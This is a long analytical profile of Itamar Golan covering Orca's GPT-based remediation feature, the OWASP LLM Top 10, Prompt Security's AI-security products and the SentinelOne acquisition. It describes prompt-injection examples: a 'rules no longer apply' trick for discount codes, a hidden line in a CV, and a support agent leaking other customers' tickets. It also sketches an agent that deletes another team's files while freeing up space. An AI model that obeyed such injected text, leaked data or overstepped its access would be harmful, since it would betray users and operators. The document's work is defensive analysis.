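# Itamar Golan's career, from data science in cybersecurity to Prompt Security and SentinelOne

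## Education and work before Prompt Security

Itamar Golan is an Israeli data scientist who founded Prompt Security with Lior Drihem in August 2023 and led it as chief executive. The company sold software that checks what passes between an organisation and generative AI systems. SentinelOne, an American security company, agreed to buy Prompt Security in August 2025.

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to a prompt. The prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model, and it can combine instructions, questions and attached data. This mixture makes prompt injection possible, in which text causes the model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application's owner. For example, if a shop tells its chatbot never to reveal discount codes, a customer might still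 get one by typing that the earlier rules no longer apply and asking for a code. Shadow AI is a separate and more ordinary problem, in which employees use AI tools without the knowledge or approval of their organisation's security team, for instance by pasting a confidential contract into a public chatbot to get a summary.

Most of the evidence about Golan's studies, army service and first job comes from interviews he gave after becoming a founder. Documents from 2023 provide evidence of his time at Orca Security, his last employer before Prompt Security.

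### Education and military service

Golan traces his interest in mathematics, data and AI to high school. In *Prompt Security*, a Pulse 2.0 interview from when the company was emerging from stealth, he said his thesis was about transformers, the neural network design behind today's LLMs, and added, "Little did we know back in 2017." After the company was sold, he also told VentureBeat that he had studied transformer architectures well before they became the basis of language models.

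The transformer design came out in 2017, so a thesis on it from that year would have been very early work. But the remark could also mean that he started the thesis then, or only that the design dates from then. Neither interview gives the thesis title, the university or the degree, and where he studied is not established.

Golan and Drihem served in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, according to articles in two Israeli business outlets, Globes (*Despite reserve duty, startup Prompt Security raises $5m*, 2024) and Calcalist's English-language site CTech (*Prompt Security raises $18 million Series A to protect enterprises*). Neither article gives dates or duties. Both cover funding rounds, so the detail probably came from the founders.

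### From Check Point to Orca Security

Golan first worked as a data scientist at Check Point, an Israeli company best known for its firewalls. He then moved to Orca Security, a younger Israeli company that looks for security risks in its customers' cloud accounts. He told Okta, an identity-software company whose venture arm invested in Prompt Security, that he had spent a decade in data science, cybersecurity and the overlap between them, and had developed AI models for organisational security at both companies. Globes writes that he spent years building and securing machine learning systems there. None of these accounts describes what the Check Point models did or when he worked on them. A decade ending in August 2023 would have begun in 2013, so he would already have been working for about four years by the time of his 2017 thesis, unless he was counting his army years.

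Accounts of Golan's rank differ. Dark Reading's *GPT Emerges as Key AI Tech for Security Vendors*, quoting an Orca product announcement, calls him "head of data science" and Drihem director of innovation. The listing for *How To Use ChatGPT & AI in Multi-Cloud Security*, an Orca webinar by Golan, Drihem and Galea, lists both men under those titles. CTech writes that Golan founded the "AI divisions" at both Check Point and Orca. His own biography, on SC Media's page *Itamar Golan*, describes him only as "leading initiatives" at the two companies, which is close to what he told Okta.

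These descriptions could all be true. A head of data science may well have set up his team, and a press officer may well call that team a division. But the Orca title is the most reliable, because it is the only one his employer published while he held it. There is no title from his time at Check Point, and the claim that he founded a division there comes only from one sentence in a funding story.

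CTech's story also seems to get Drihem's career slightly wrong. It says he was Director of Innovation at Check Point before he joined Orca "alongside" Golan. Dark Reading gives that as his title at Orca, as does Microsoft's *Orca Security combines the power of GPT-4* (2023), a customer story in which Drihem is one of the main speakers. He may have held the same title at both companies, but CTech more likely made a mistake. Golan says only that he met Drihem at Orca. It is unclear when the two left, because Microsoft's page still quoted Drihem under his Orca title and is dated 28 August 2023, the same month he and Golan founded their company.

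### The remediation feature

Orca's software scans customers' accounts with cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft and raises an alert when it finds a risk, such as a database that anyone on the internet can open. Someone then has to work out the steps to fix it. In SC Media's *Orca Security to offer first ChatGPT extension for cloud security purposes*, the analyst Melinda Marks said that security teams received too many alerts and took too long to rank them and decide what to do about each. In January 2023, Orca began using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to write the fixes.

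Orca Security explained the mechanism in a blog post, which Dark Reading attributes to Drihem and Golan jointly. An alert enters the pipeline with information about the assets it affects, how an attacker could reach them and the damage that could follow. Orca's software prepares this data and passes it through several layers of filtering, so that only the information the model needs goes to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. The model then explains how to fix the issue. The fix may involve commands to type, steps to follow in the cloud provider's console, or changes to the text files that tools such as Terraform use to build a cloud system. The user can ask follow-up questions. The steps can also go straight into a ticket in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work, so the engineer assigned the repair also receives the instructions.

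Orca's claim in the post that it improved the results by "fine-tuning" the models on its own security data needs some caution. In machine learning, fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples, but the post describes no training step in the pipeline, and a few lines later it uses the same word for users adjusting the fix with follow-up questions. Orca's blog post of May 2023 instead credits testing and rewording the prompts. It also lists the Jira option as new, although the January post had already described it.

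Privacy concerns made the January version harder to sell. Deborah Galea, Orca's director of product marketing, told Microsoft that customers worried about privacy even though Orca was already masking identifying details. They had to meet health-data and data-protection rules, and Orca did not know how long OpenAI would keep the data or whether it would train future models on it. On 4 May 2023 Orca Security (2023) announced that it had moved to GPT-4, a stronger model, which it accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Drihem said the switch took about ten minutes because the API was the same apart from how a program logs in. A formal agreement with Microsoft let Orca offer the feature to all its customers, whereas the lack of one with OpenAI had often been "a deal-breaker".

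Orca Security described the masking in more detail in a May blog post. Every request passes through Orca's own servers, which remove any link to the customer's organisation or cloud account. The software replaces the names, identifiers and properties of assets, and substitutes placeholders for email addresses, domains and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network). When the reply comes back, the software restores the original data. Follow-up questions are handled the same way. Placeholders have an advantage over deletion because a command to repair a particular storage folder is useless without the folder's name, and the placeholder marks where to restore it.

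This example alert follows the order of steps in Orca's descriptions, but everything else in it, including the company, the data and the form of the placeholders, is invented.

1. Orca's scanner finds that a storage folder called "harbour-payroll", belonging to a firm named Harbour Foods, is readable by anyone. The alert records the folder, its owner (dana@harbourfoods.example), an outside download from the IP address 203.0.113.7 and the likely harm, a leak of salary data.
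2. A member of the firm's security team opens the alert and asks for a fix in the form of Amazon commands.
3. Orca's software builds the prompt. It drops the firm's name and account, and writes ASSET_1 for the folder, EMAIL_1 for the owner and IP_1 for the address.
4. GPT-4 receives a description of a publicly readable folder named ASSET_1. It returns a command that blocks public access to ASSET_1, with a suggestion that EMAIL_1 check what IP_1 downloaded.
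5. Orca's software puts "harbour-payroll", Dana's address and the IP address back in their places.
6. The security analyst reads the result, then runs the command or puts it in a Jira ticket for the engineer in charge of the folder.

The masking hides whose folder it is but doesn't make the command correct. If Harbour Foods also kept its website's public pictures in that folder, the fix would take them offline, so somebody has to read the command before running it. Orca conceded in its January post that any use of an AI model carries some uncertainty, and Microsoft's page describes customers reviewing the scripts before they run them.

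Drihem told Microsoft that a repair took minutes instead of hours, and Orca wrote of dramatic reductions in the average time to fix a problem. But neither Microsoft nor Orca published a measurement, and both were selling the service, so it is hard to say how much time the feature saved. There is better evidence that Orca was early. Microsoft called it the first security provider to build OpenAI's GPT API into its product, while Marks said only that Orca's was the first such announcement her firm had seen from a cloud security company. Both accounts are consistent with Golan's own phrase to VentureBeat, "one of the earliest". Orca kept developing the idea without him, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that November that Orca had added Amazon's AI service Bedrock as a third option.

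Golan told both Pulse 2.0 and VentureBeat that he and Drihem had used GPT-2 and GPT-3, but Orca's January post mentions only GPT-3, in the version it calls "Da-Vinci-03". They may have tried a prototype on GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, before the product came out, though neither of Orca's two posts mentions one. In the Pulse 2.0 interview, from about the start of 2024, Golan also said that OpenAI had released its first API a year and a half earlier, but OpenAI launched it in 2020.

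He also says that the project showed him a new attack surface, meaning that any application with GPT-like abilities would be open to new kinds of attack. He described this to Okta as a turn from building AI for security to building security for AI. His reasoning is easy to reconstruct from the feature. An alert carries text from the customer's systems, such as the names and labels of assets, and an intruder who could edit a label could write an instruction into it. Unless the filters caught it, the pipeline would deliver that instruction to the model. But Orca's posts from 2023 discuss privacy and accuracy, not prompt injection, so the only evidence that the project gave Golan this insight is his own later account.

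### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

There is better evidence that he was working on such attacks by the summer of 2023. OWASP (2023) names both him and Drihem as contributors to version 0.9 of its list of security risks in LLM applications, a release candidate it circulated shortly before the company's founding. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes "Top 10" lists of the most critical weaknesses in various kinds of software, mainly to help developers avoid them.

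The LLM list began as one man's weekend project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*, Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security, wrote version 0.1 alone in the spring of 2023 because he could find no comprehensive guide to the subject, and the foundation approved the project in May. Volunteers then wrote up 43 possible threats (Infosecurity Magazine gives the number as over 45) and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Sub-teams of at least 12 people examined each entry. OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on 1 August, with the risks in order of criticality:

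1. Prompt injection.
2. Insecure output handling: an application passes the model's output to other software without checking it.
3. Training data poisoning: someone tampers with the data from which the model learns.
4. Model denial of service: an attacker makes the model do so much work that the service slows down or becomes expensive.
5. Supply chain vulnerabilities: weak points in datasets, models or add-ons from other suppliers.
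6. Sensitive information disclosure: the model reveals confidential data in its replies.
7. Insecure plugin design: add-ons that accept unsafe input or lack proper access control.
8. Excessive agency: the model has more functions, permissions or independence than it should.
9. Overreliance: people or systems trust the output without oversight.
10. Model theft.

John Sotiropoulos, one of the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection came first because it arises whatever model a developer picks and however the application uses it. Version 1.1, which OWASP (2023) released on 16 October, attributes the weakness to LLMs not separating instructions from outside data, since both arrive as ordinary language. The list distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types to the model, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in a web page or file that the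 model will later read. In one scenario in version 0.9, a job applicant hides a line in a CV, using size-one type that matches the background colour. The recruiter cannot see the line, but the model processes it and recommends the applicant.

OWASP's editors saw no foolproof defence inside the model, so they recommend safeguards around it. Developers should give the model only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve risky actions such as deleting emails, mark outside text as untrusted, and treat the model itself as an untrusted user.

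Judged against this list, Orca's feature looks fairly cautious. Masking limits the sensitive information that the model receives. An analyst reads each command before running it, so the model's output does not reach the customer's systems unchecked, which is the risk in insecure output handling. That protection weakens when a tired analyst pastes a command without reading it. Overreliance is a real concern because Drihem's selling point to Microsoft was that companies without skilled staff could use the fixes too.

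OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in September 2026. By then, the project's community had passed 30,000 members. Prompt injection still ranks first, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

Golan's profile on Qwoted, a site where journalists look for experts, lists him as a "Core Member" of the OWASP project, and his SC Media biography describes him as a "core contributor". Infosecurity Magazine counted 15 core members and more than 100 active contributors. OWASP's own lists print the core team's names in blue but give no written ranks. In the text layer of the version 0.9 file, 14 names are separate from the main alphabetical list, including those of Golan, Sotiropoulos and Wilson, who led the project. Drihem's name is in the main list. Golan was therefore probably on the core team and Drihem an ordinary contributor, though this is inferred from the file's layout.

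Neither version's contributor list shows which entries Golan worked on. *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2024), published by his own company, Prompt Security, gives the fullest description of his work. It says that he and other contributors assessed and refined the wording of various vulnerabilities and decided which versions should go forward. The company calls his role "significant", and he told Okta that "we played a key role". Prompt Security also became a sponsor of the project, and Golan's praise on the OWASP website is a sponsor's statement, not independent evidence of what he did in 2023.

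## Building Prompt Security, 2023 to 2025

Golan and Drihem founded Prompt Security in August 2023, with Drihem as chief technology officer. Most of the evidence for the next two years comes from the company's announcements and Golan's interviews. The press largely repeated them, so most of the figures are the company's own claims.

### Founding and funding

Golan says the Orca feature taught him that attackers would find new ways into any application built on a language model, and this was his main reason for starting the company. He also worried about what employees typed into AI tools. In Techstrong.ai's *Prompt Security Launches With Platform to Secure Generative AI*, he argued that an AI provider can train its next model on that text, and that the model could then reproduce it for strangers. Prompt Security (2024) supported this by citing Google research showing that people could get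 ChatGPT to reveal text from its training data. The research is good evidence that models can leak, but weaker evidence that any particular contract an employee pastes in will leak, because the provider may never train on that conversation.

Pavel Livshiz of Hetz Ventures, an Israeli fund, told SiliconANGLE (*Prompt Security raises $5M to ensure LLMs don't give up corporate secrets*, 2024) that his firm had spent months searching for the right team in this field. Globes reported that when war broke out in October 2023, the army called Golan up for a month of reserve duty at the front, and he spoke to funds and potential customers at night. He told Globes that the company turned down five further investment offers, though some potential customers were reluctant to work with an Israeli company at the time.

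| Date | Event | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Golan and Drihem found the company | |
| October 2023 | $5 million seed round (first investment), led by Hetz Ventures | |
| January 2024 | Public launch and announcement of the seed round | 12 |
| November 2024 | $18 million Series A (the next, larger round), led by Jump Capital | 30 |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne agrees to buy the company | about 50 |

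Sources disagree about the date of the seed round. Globes' *SentinelOne to buy Israeli startup Prompt Security for $300m* (2025) puts it in August 2023, Calcalist's *M&A spotlight shifts to Lasso, Aim, and Pillar* puts it in January 2024, and an earlier Globes article puts it in October 2023. October is the most likely date, because the earlier Globes article was published only three months later and was based on an interview with Golan. August is probably when the company was founded, and January is probably when the round was announced.

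The number of customers Prompt Security had at launch is also unclear. In its launch release, the company claimed to be helping "dozens of high-profile companies". But Golan told Techstrong.ai that same week that about a dozen organisations had the product, mostly as test partners or on trials, and that he hoped to turn most of them into paying customers within months. His account is more believable because it is less flattering to the company. The release also quotes praise from Mandy Andress, the CISO of the software company Elastic, and lists Elastic's CISO among the investors.

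The Series A valued the company at $60 million, according to PitchBook data in Globes. Two of the new investors, Okta and the networking company F5, were also business partners. In the press release for the round, Prompt Security reported that its revenue had quadrupled and its number of customers had grown fivefold since January. Golan gave the same figures in *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), but CTech quotes him as saying that revenue had quintupled and the number of customers had doubled.

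If revenue grew fourfold and customers fivefold, the average customer was paying a fifth less than before, but if revenue grew fivefold and customers only doubled, the average was two and a half times as high. The first version is more likely, because the release and Golan's post agree on it. Neither gives revenue in dollars, and a company with a dozen users, mostly on trials, could quadruple its revenue with a few contracts. Calcalist put the revenue of Israeli start-ups of this kind at under $10 million.

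In its Series A release, Prompt Security wrote that Drihem spent 18 years at Check Point and rose to director of innovation there. So CTech probably took that title from Prompt Security instead of confusing Check Point with Orca, and Drihem may well have held it at both Check Point and Orca.

### How the product works

Golan told Okta that the product had two parts, one for employees who use outside AI tools and one for AI applications that a company builds itself.

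The first half runs as a browser extension or a small program on the employee's computer. It recognises AI tools by patterns of use, and Prompt Security claimed it could identify thousands this way. The security team gets an inventory of who used which tool, when and with what prompt. An administrator can set rules for each department and choose whether the software logs, changes or blocks a prompt that breaks them.

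Suppose Dana, who works in payroll at a fictional company called Harbour Foods, wants ChatGPT's help with an email. The company has connected Prompt Security to Okta, which staff use to log in, so the software can tell which department she works in. The administrator lets payroll staff use ChatGPT but wants personal and bank details removed. Dana types, "Write an apology to Tom Reyes (tom@harbourfoods.example). We paid his March salary into the wrong account, 40718835."

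The extension scans the text before it reaches ChatGPT. Prompt Security's own language models identify the name, the email address and the account number, using the surrounding words as well as the format of the data. ChatGPT receives "Write an apology to [NAME] ([EMAIL]). We paid his March salary into the wrong account, [ACCOUNT]." The placeholders are invented too. Dana sees a short message explaining the risk, and the software checks ChatGPT's reply for harmful content. The administrator can later see that she used ChatGPT and what she asked.

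ChatGPT can write that apology without knowing who Tom is. The method is less useful when the task depends on the missing data, such as finding the mistyped number in a list of accounts. Orca's feature put the original values back into the reply, but Prompt Security's launch release and data sheet don't mention this step, so Dana may have to add Tom's name herself. Employees also lose some privacy, because their employer can now read what they ask.

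One customer, the HR software company HiBob, installed the extension in Chrome, Safari and Brave. HiBob's CISO, Tamir Ronen, said in a case study published by SentinelOne that the checks caused no delay. The company also reported that hesitant teams such as legal and customer support took up AI tools faster. The case study gives no figures for leaks before and after the installation, or for how often the software missed something.

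Prompt Security also sold a version for programmers. According to the company's *The Complete Platform for GenAI Security* (2024), it removed passwords, personal data and other secrets from code before an AI coding assistant received it. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) adds that the software looked for security flaws in the code these assistants wrote.

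The second half protects applications such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. Prompt Security's *Prompt for Homegrown Apps* lists several ways to connect one. With a reverse proxy, a server that sits between the application and the model, the developer changes the address to which the application sends its requests, and every prompt then passes through Prompt Security's software first. It works in this order:

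1. A customer types a message to the chatbot, and the application sends it on with its own instructions.
2. The software looks for prompt injection, for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and for floods of requests meant to run up the operator's bill. It can block the message at this point.
3. If the message passes, the model receives it and writes a reply.
4. The software checks the reply for confidential data and for harmful or off-brand content before the customer sees it.
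5. It logs the exchange for the security team.

Customers can run the software on their own servers, which matters to a bank that doesn't want its clients' messages passing through another company. Golan calls this half of the product a firewall for AI. The comparison is a little generous, since a basic network firewall applies fixed rules to data such as addresses, while this software has to assess the intent behind a sentence.

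### Golan's business choices

Golan wanted companies to allow AI under supervision instead of banning it. He said at the launch that adopting the technology was "key to business survival", and he wanted security chiefs to make adoption possible. Removing the sensitive part of a prompt suits this aim better than blocking the whole prompt, because the employee still gets an answer. He later told VentureBeat that many customers were surprised by how much faster AI use spread once it was managed.

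His case depends on employees using these tools regardless of the rules. As evidence, the Series A release cited "customer research" which found that the average enterprise used 67 generative AI tools, almost 90% of them without a proper licence or approval, and that 39% of the tools had settings that let them train on the enterprise's data. Arghire's *Prompt Security Raises $18 Million for Gen-AI Security Platform* attributed these numbers to the company. They come from organisations using its product, which were probably more worried about shadow AI than most, or had more of it. The release doesn't give the number of customers or explain whether one visit to a website counts as using a tool.

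Golan told VentureBeat that about 40% of AI apps train on users' data by default. That figure sounds similar, but it refers to a catalogue of over 12,000 apps, and an app's default setting isn't the same as the setting on a company's paid account.

Prompt Security's *Shadow AI at Scale* (2026) reports that organisations with 200 to 1,000 employees used an average of 45 AI websites a month, and those with 1,000 to 5,000 used 72. About 1.6% of prompts broke a policy, mostly by including sensitive data. The company calculates that 100 employees who each write ten prompts a day would commit 180 violations daily, but the correct figure at that rate is 16.

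Other surveys support the general point, though not the exact numbers. Communications of the ACM's *The Real Significant Threat of Shadow AI* cites a Telus Digital survey in which 68% of enterprise employees said they used public AI assistants through personal accounts, and 57% admitted entering sensitive information. Shadow AI may also make breaches more expensive. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, cites 2025 IBM research that found breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI, although such organisations may be careless in other ways too.

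The ACM article also describes a programmer who has no approved tool and uses an unapproved AI website on a phone. The example is a fair argument against bans, but it shows a gap in Golan's product, because a browser extension on a work laptop can't monitor activity on the phone.

He also refused to sell protection against prompt injection or data leaks as a single feature, which he considered "a dead end". He presented Prompt Security as a control layer for all use of AI in a company, whether by employees, applications or AI agents (systems that take actions with software tools). His reasons were commercial as well as technical. He argued that a feature competes for money in an existing budget, while a new category can get its own budget, a higher price and the attention of the CISO. Yet in the same interview he said something close to the opposite, that the most successful CISOs got money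 for AI security by presenting it as an extension of data protection they already had to do.

The launch release supports his memory of the broad approach, since it already called the product a "one-stop" platform covering both employees and applications. It is harder to say that he built the category, because Calcalist described a sizable group of Israeli start-ups that emerged in 2023 to do similar work, including Lasso Security, Aim Security and Pillar Security.

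Golan says he chose depth over a long list of customers. He worked closely with a few serious ones on how they introduced AI, and they shaped the product in return. He also accepted slow sales and difficult engineering to suit large organisations, for example by letting them host the software themselves. The customers CTech named in late 2024 included the cruise company Royal Caribbean, the software firm 10x Banking and St. Joseph's Healthcare. One version of the growth figures, with five times the revenue from twice as many customers, fits this strategy, but the company's own version has customers growing faster than revenue.

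### The support-agent incident

Golan told VentureBeat about an incident that pushed him to put more work into the second half of the product. A large company in a highly regulated industry had launched an AI customer support agent. It had the usual defences, including regular tests in which security staff play the attacker. Within weeks, a user with no technical background found that they could get the agent to reveal information from other customers' support tickets and from internal case summaries through ordinary conversation.

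Golan is the only source for this story, and he doesn't name the company or give a date. The story is plausible, but he has an interest in telling it because he sells protection for such agents. He concluded that AI makes systems "hackable" by people who previously lacked the skills. His company then sped up its work on runtime protection (checking an AI system's inputs and outputs while people use it), including checks for one customer's data in another customer's conversation. It began to warn buyers about their public chatbots as well as their employees.

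But the story supports another fix at least as strongly. Pogorelec reports guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon's cloud division. "The model is never the control," the guidance says. It recommends limiting each search to what the user may see and filtering the results before they reach the model. If a person can't open a record through the normal application, the agent working for that person shouldn't be able to open it either. If the support agent looked up tickets in a database, limiting the search to the customer's own tickets would have prevented it from revealing anyone else's, whatever the customer wrote.

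### How far checking prompts can go

Security bodies have become fairly blunt about the limits of filters. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the problem in its December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an old attack, a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent it by passing the text to the database separately from the command. They can't do this with a language model because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in front of it. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way developers can fix SQL injection.

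He accepts that filters, special training and marking outside text as data can lower the risk. But a filter for known bad phrases will fail, because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. Prompt Security's software is more capable than a list of phrases because it uses language models to judge the text, but those models also have to read the attacker's text, so the same weakness may affect them.

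David C recommends fixed limits on what the system can do. A model reading a stranger's email, for example, should have no more power than the stranger. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

In its 2024 data sheet, Prompt Security offered to "fully protect" an organisation from all the risks of generative AI, and Golan told Okta that the product made sure "no prompt injections are being performed". He also told Techstrong.ai that detection was accurate with few false alarms, but he gave no figures for either.

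In 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In December, Mick McNeil, the head of another AI vendor, told Constantin (2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*) that no vendor could honestly promise to catch every injection.

OWASP's 2026 list is more ambiguous. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks are publicly recorded. That would support Golan's case that defences are worth buying, but the low numbers could also mean that the attack is less common in practice than experts fear. OWASP still mainly advises putting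 safeguards around the model, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions.

This affects the two halves of Prompt Security's product differently. Dana isn't trying to defeat the software, so a filter that catches most of her slips is useful even if it misses some. But an attacker can keep trying. If a filter caught 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their odds further.

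By the same arithmetic, Golan's runtime protection is still useful. David C recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can reveal them. If the operator cut off a user after five blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding before then would fall to about 5%, at least until they opened another account.

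## The sale to SentinelOne and the founders' role there

SentinelOne is a cybersecurity company in Mountain View, California, that Tomer Weingarten and two others founded in 2013. Its main product, the Singularity Platform, detects and stops attacks on computers and cloud systems. The company trades on the New York Stock Exchange and was worth about $6 billion when it agreed to buy Prompt Security.

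Press reports cover the first days of the sale, and SentinelOne's audited annual report gives the completion date and the price. There is much less evidence about what Golan and Drihem did afterwards.

### Announcement and completion

On 4 August 2025, Calcalist revealed the deal, and Globes, citing unnamed sources, put the price at $250 million to $300 million. SentinelOne confirmed the next day that it had signed a binding agreement, subject to regulatory approval and other conditions. According to Calcalist's *SentinelOne announces Prompt Security acquisition, expands into GenAI security*, it would pay in cash and shares and expected to complete the deal in its third fiscal quarter, which ran from August to October.

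In its annual report, SentinelOne (2026) gives the completion date as 5 September 2025, exactly a month after the announcement.

### The price

The companies gave no price in August. Calcalist estimated about $250 million, and VentureBeat later used the same estimate.

SentinelOne recorded a price of $160.2 million for Prompt Security. This included $133.6 million in cash and $17.2 million in SentinelOne shares. SentinelOne held back another $8.6 million to cover possible claims against the sellers, such as claims over undisclosed debts. The remaining $0.9 million was for stock options that it took over from Prompt Security.

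Accounting rules probably explain part of the gap between this figure and the press estimates. The deal included 1,555,099 SentinelOne shares valued at $17.2 million, or about $11 each, but SentinelOne valued the restricted shares it granted that year at an average of $19.10. Some of the sellers can probably keep their shares only if they go on working for SentinelOne, in which case the shares count as future pay and not as part of the price. SentinelOne did this when it bought PingSafe, a cloud security company, in 2024, recording a price of $83.0 million and treating a further $46.9 million in shares and options as pay.

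Even with every share and option valued at $19.10, the Prompt Security deal would total about $180 million at most, $70 million below Calcalist's estimate. The press may also have counted other payments to keep staff. But SentinelOne reported only $3.3 million in stock-based pay from the deal for the financial year ending in January 2026, so a large hidden package of shares seems unlikely, and the estimates were probably too high.

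The table compares each price with the $23 million that Prompt Security had raised in its two rounds and with its $60 million valuation of November 2024.

| Price | Multiple of the $23 million raised | Multiple of the $60 million valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $160.2 million (SentinelOne's accounts) | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| $250 million (Calcalist's estimate) | 10.9 | 4.2 |
| $300 million (top of Globes' estimate) | 13.0 | 5.0 |

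The last column better measures how much value the company gained, because it compares two prices for the whole company. At the recorded price, Prompt Security's value rose by a factor of 2.7 in about nine months. That is a good result for the investors who bought in at a $60 million valuation, but only about half the fivefold gain that Globes thought possible.

In addition to what it paid the sellers, SentinelOne recorded a $30 million tax expense for bringing Prompt Security's intellectual property into its own corporate structure, under a settlement with the Israeli tax authority. Transaction expenses came to another $2.7 million.

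SentinelOne's accounts value Prompt Security's technology at $20 million and its customer relationships at $1.6 million, about 1% of the price. Most of the rest, $131.3 million, was goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to particular assets. SentinelOne attributes the goodwill mainly to Prompt Security's workforce, a team of about 50 people, and to the benefits it expected from combining the two businesses.

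SentinelOne also gave Prompt Security's technology an expected life of two years, compared with five for the technology of Observo, a data company it bought the same month. The shorter life may simply reflect how fast AI security changes, but it suggests that SentinelOne expected to replace much of the existing software soon.

Golan (2025), in *Prompt Security + SentinelOne*, wrote that the company secured dozens of enterprises, including several in the Fortune 500, and had annual recurring revenue of several million dollars. The low value of its customers in the accounts can be consistent with a business of that size, since the figure depends on how much profit the buyer expects from existing contracts and for how long. SentinelOne, with about $1 billion in yearly revenue, considered the purchase's effect on its past results immaterial, apart from the stock-based pay.

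Larger security companies bought several similar businesses around this time. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 for a reported $500 million. In April 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for $700 million according to Calcalist, or more than $500 million according to SiliconANGLE. Tenable bought Apex in May for $100 million, or $105 million according to Globes. These are press figures, best treated as estimates. Prompt Security's recorded price is closer to Apex's than to the other two, but all three prices might also be lower if they came from the buyers' accounts.

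### What SentinelOne wanted

SentinelOne already had security software on its customers' computers, but it wanted to see and control how employees used AI tools there. Its *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* describes Prompt Security's program and browser extension as complementing that software, and says the purchase would speed up SentinelOne's work on preventing data leaks through generative AI.

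The purchase also made commercial sense. Customers generally pay for Singularity by the number of devices or servers it protects, and can buy extra modules later. SentinelOne's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 1,459 customers each worth at least $100,000 a year in April 2025, a few months before the deal. Prompt Security had dozens of customers. If one in ten of SentinelOne's large customers added its product, that would be about 146 new contracts, without a start-up's long search for buyers.

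SentinelOne also emphasised a newer part of the product, its MCP gateway. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside data and tools, and an MCP server is the program that provides them. The gateway checks what passes between applications and servers. It gives each server a risk score and can allow, block or filter a request, or remove data from it. SentinelOne says the gateway covers more than 13,000 known servers.

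Suppose Dana's employer, the fictional Harbour Foods, gives its payroll staff an AI assistant that can look up payments through an MCP server. Dana asks which salaries went out late this month. The assistant sends a request to the payroll server, and the gateway allows it because the server has a low risk score. The gateway then removes the account numbers from the reply, so the assistant receives only names and dates. If a colleague had connected the assistant to an unknown server advertised as a source of free payroll reports, the gateway could have blocked the request. A browser extension that only checks what Dana types would miss this exchange between the assistant and the server.

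Weingarten described the purchase as a step "from AI for security to security for AI", almost the same words Golan had used when telling Okta about his own change of direction after Orca. Golan explained the sale by arguing that companies were building AI into all their systems, so protecting it required close integration with their other security tools. SentinelOne could offer that integration as well as wider distribution.

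This doesn't quite fit his earlier strategy of building a new category with its own budget. Golan promised that Prompt Security would continue as an "independent AI security platform" with more resources. But SiliconANGLE reported on the day of the announcement that SentinelOne planned to integrate the technology into Singularity. The two plans conflict if "independent" meant that the company would go on developing a separate platform, but not if it meant that customers could still buy the product separately.

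### The product in 2026

Prompt Security kept its name but became part of a larger product. Its website now uses the brand "Prompt Security from SentinelOne", and a trade fair listing on it-sa 365 describes it as SentinelOne's AI security platform, "built into" Singularity.

Its main new product in 2026 is Prompt AI Agent Security, which SentinelOne was presenting at the security industry's RSAC conference, CXO Insight ME reported in March. The product finds the AI agents running in an organisation and lets the security team set rules for them, according to TechTouchAsia's *New SentinelOne AI security offerings* (2026). Prompt Security also offers tools on its website for tracking and securing OpenClaw, an AI agent that employees may install without telling anyone. Shadow AI now includes agents that act for employees as well as websites they visit.

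To support the launch, SentinelOne cited a forecast from Gartner, a research firm, that spending on AI cybersecurity would grow by 73.9% a year from 2024 to 2029. At that rate the market would be about 16 times as large after five years. But Gartner's definition covers AI that helps security teams as well as products that protect AI, so the forecast doesn't show how fast Prompt Security's own market will grow.

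SentinelOne announced Singularity Agentic Detection and Response on 21 October 2026 at its OneCon conference in Las Vegas. Alspach (2026) reports in *SentinelOne CEO's 5 Boldest AI Statements At OneCon 2026* that the product finds agents, controls their access, and detects and stops harmful behaviour. Weingarten argued that written rules are not enough because "a policy document cannot stop a running process".

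Watching an agent's behaviour can catch problems that checking prompts would miss. For example, an agent asked to free up space on a shared drive might start deleting another team's only copies of its contracts. The request contains no attack and no confidential data, so a prompt filter would have nothing to block. Software that watches the agent could detect and stop the deletions. Limiting the agent's access could prevent them altogether, and is closer to David C's advice to restrict what an AI system can do. It is unclear how much of the new product comes from Prompt Security's software.

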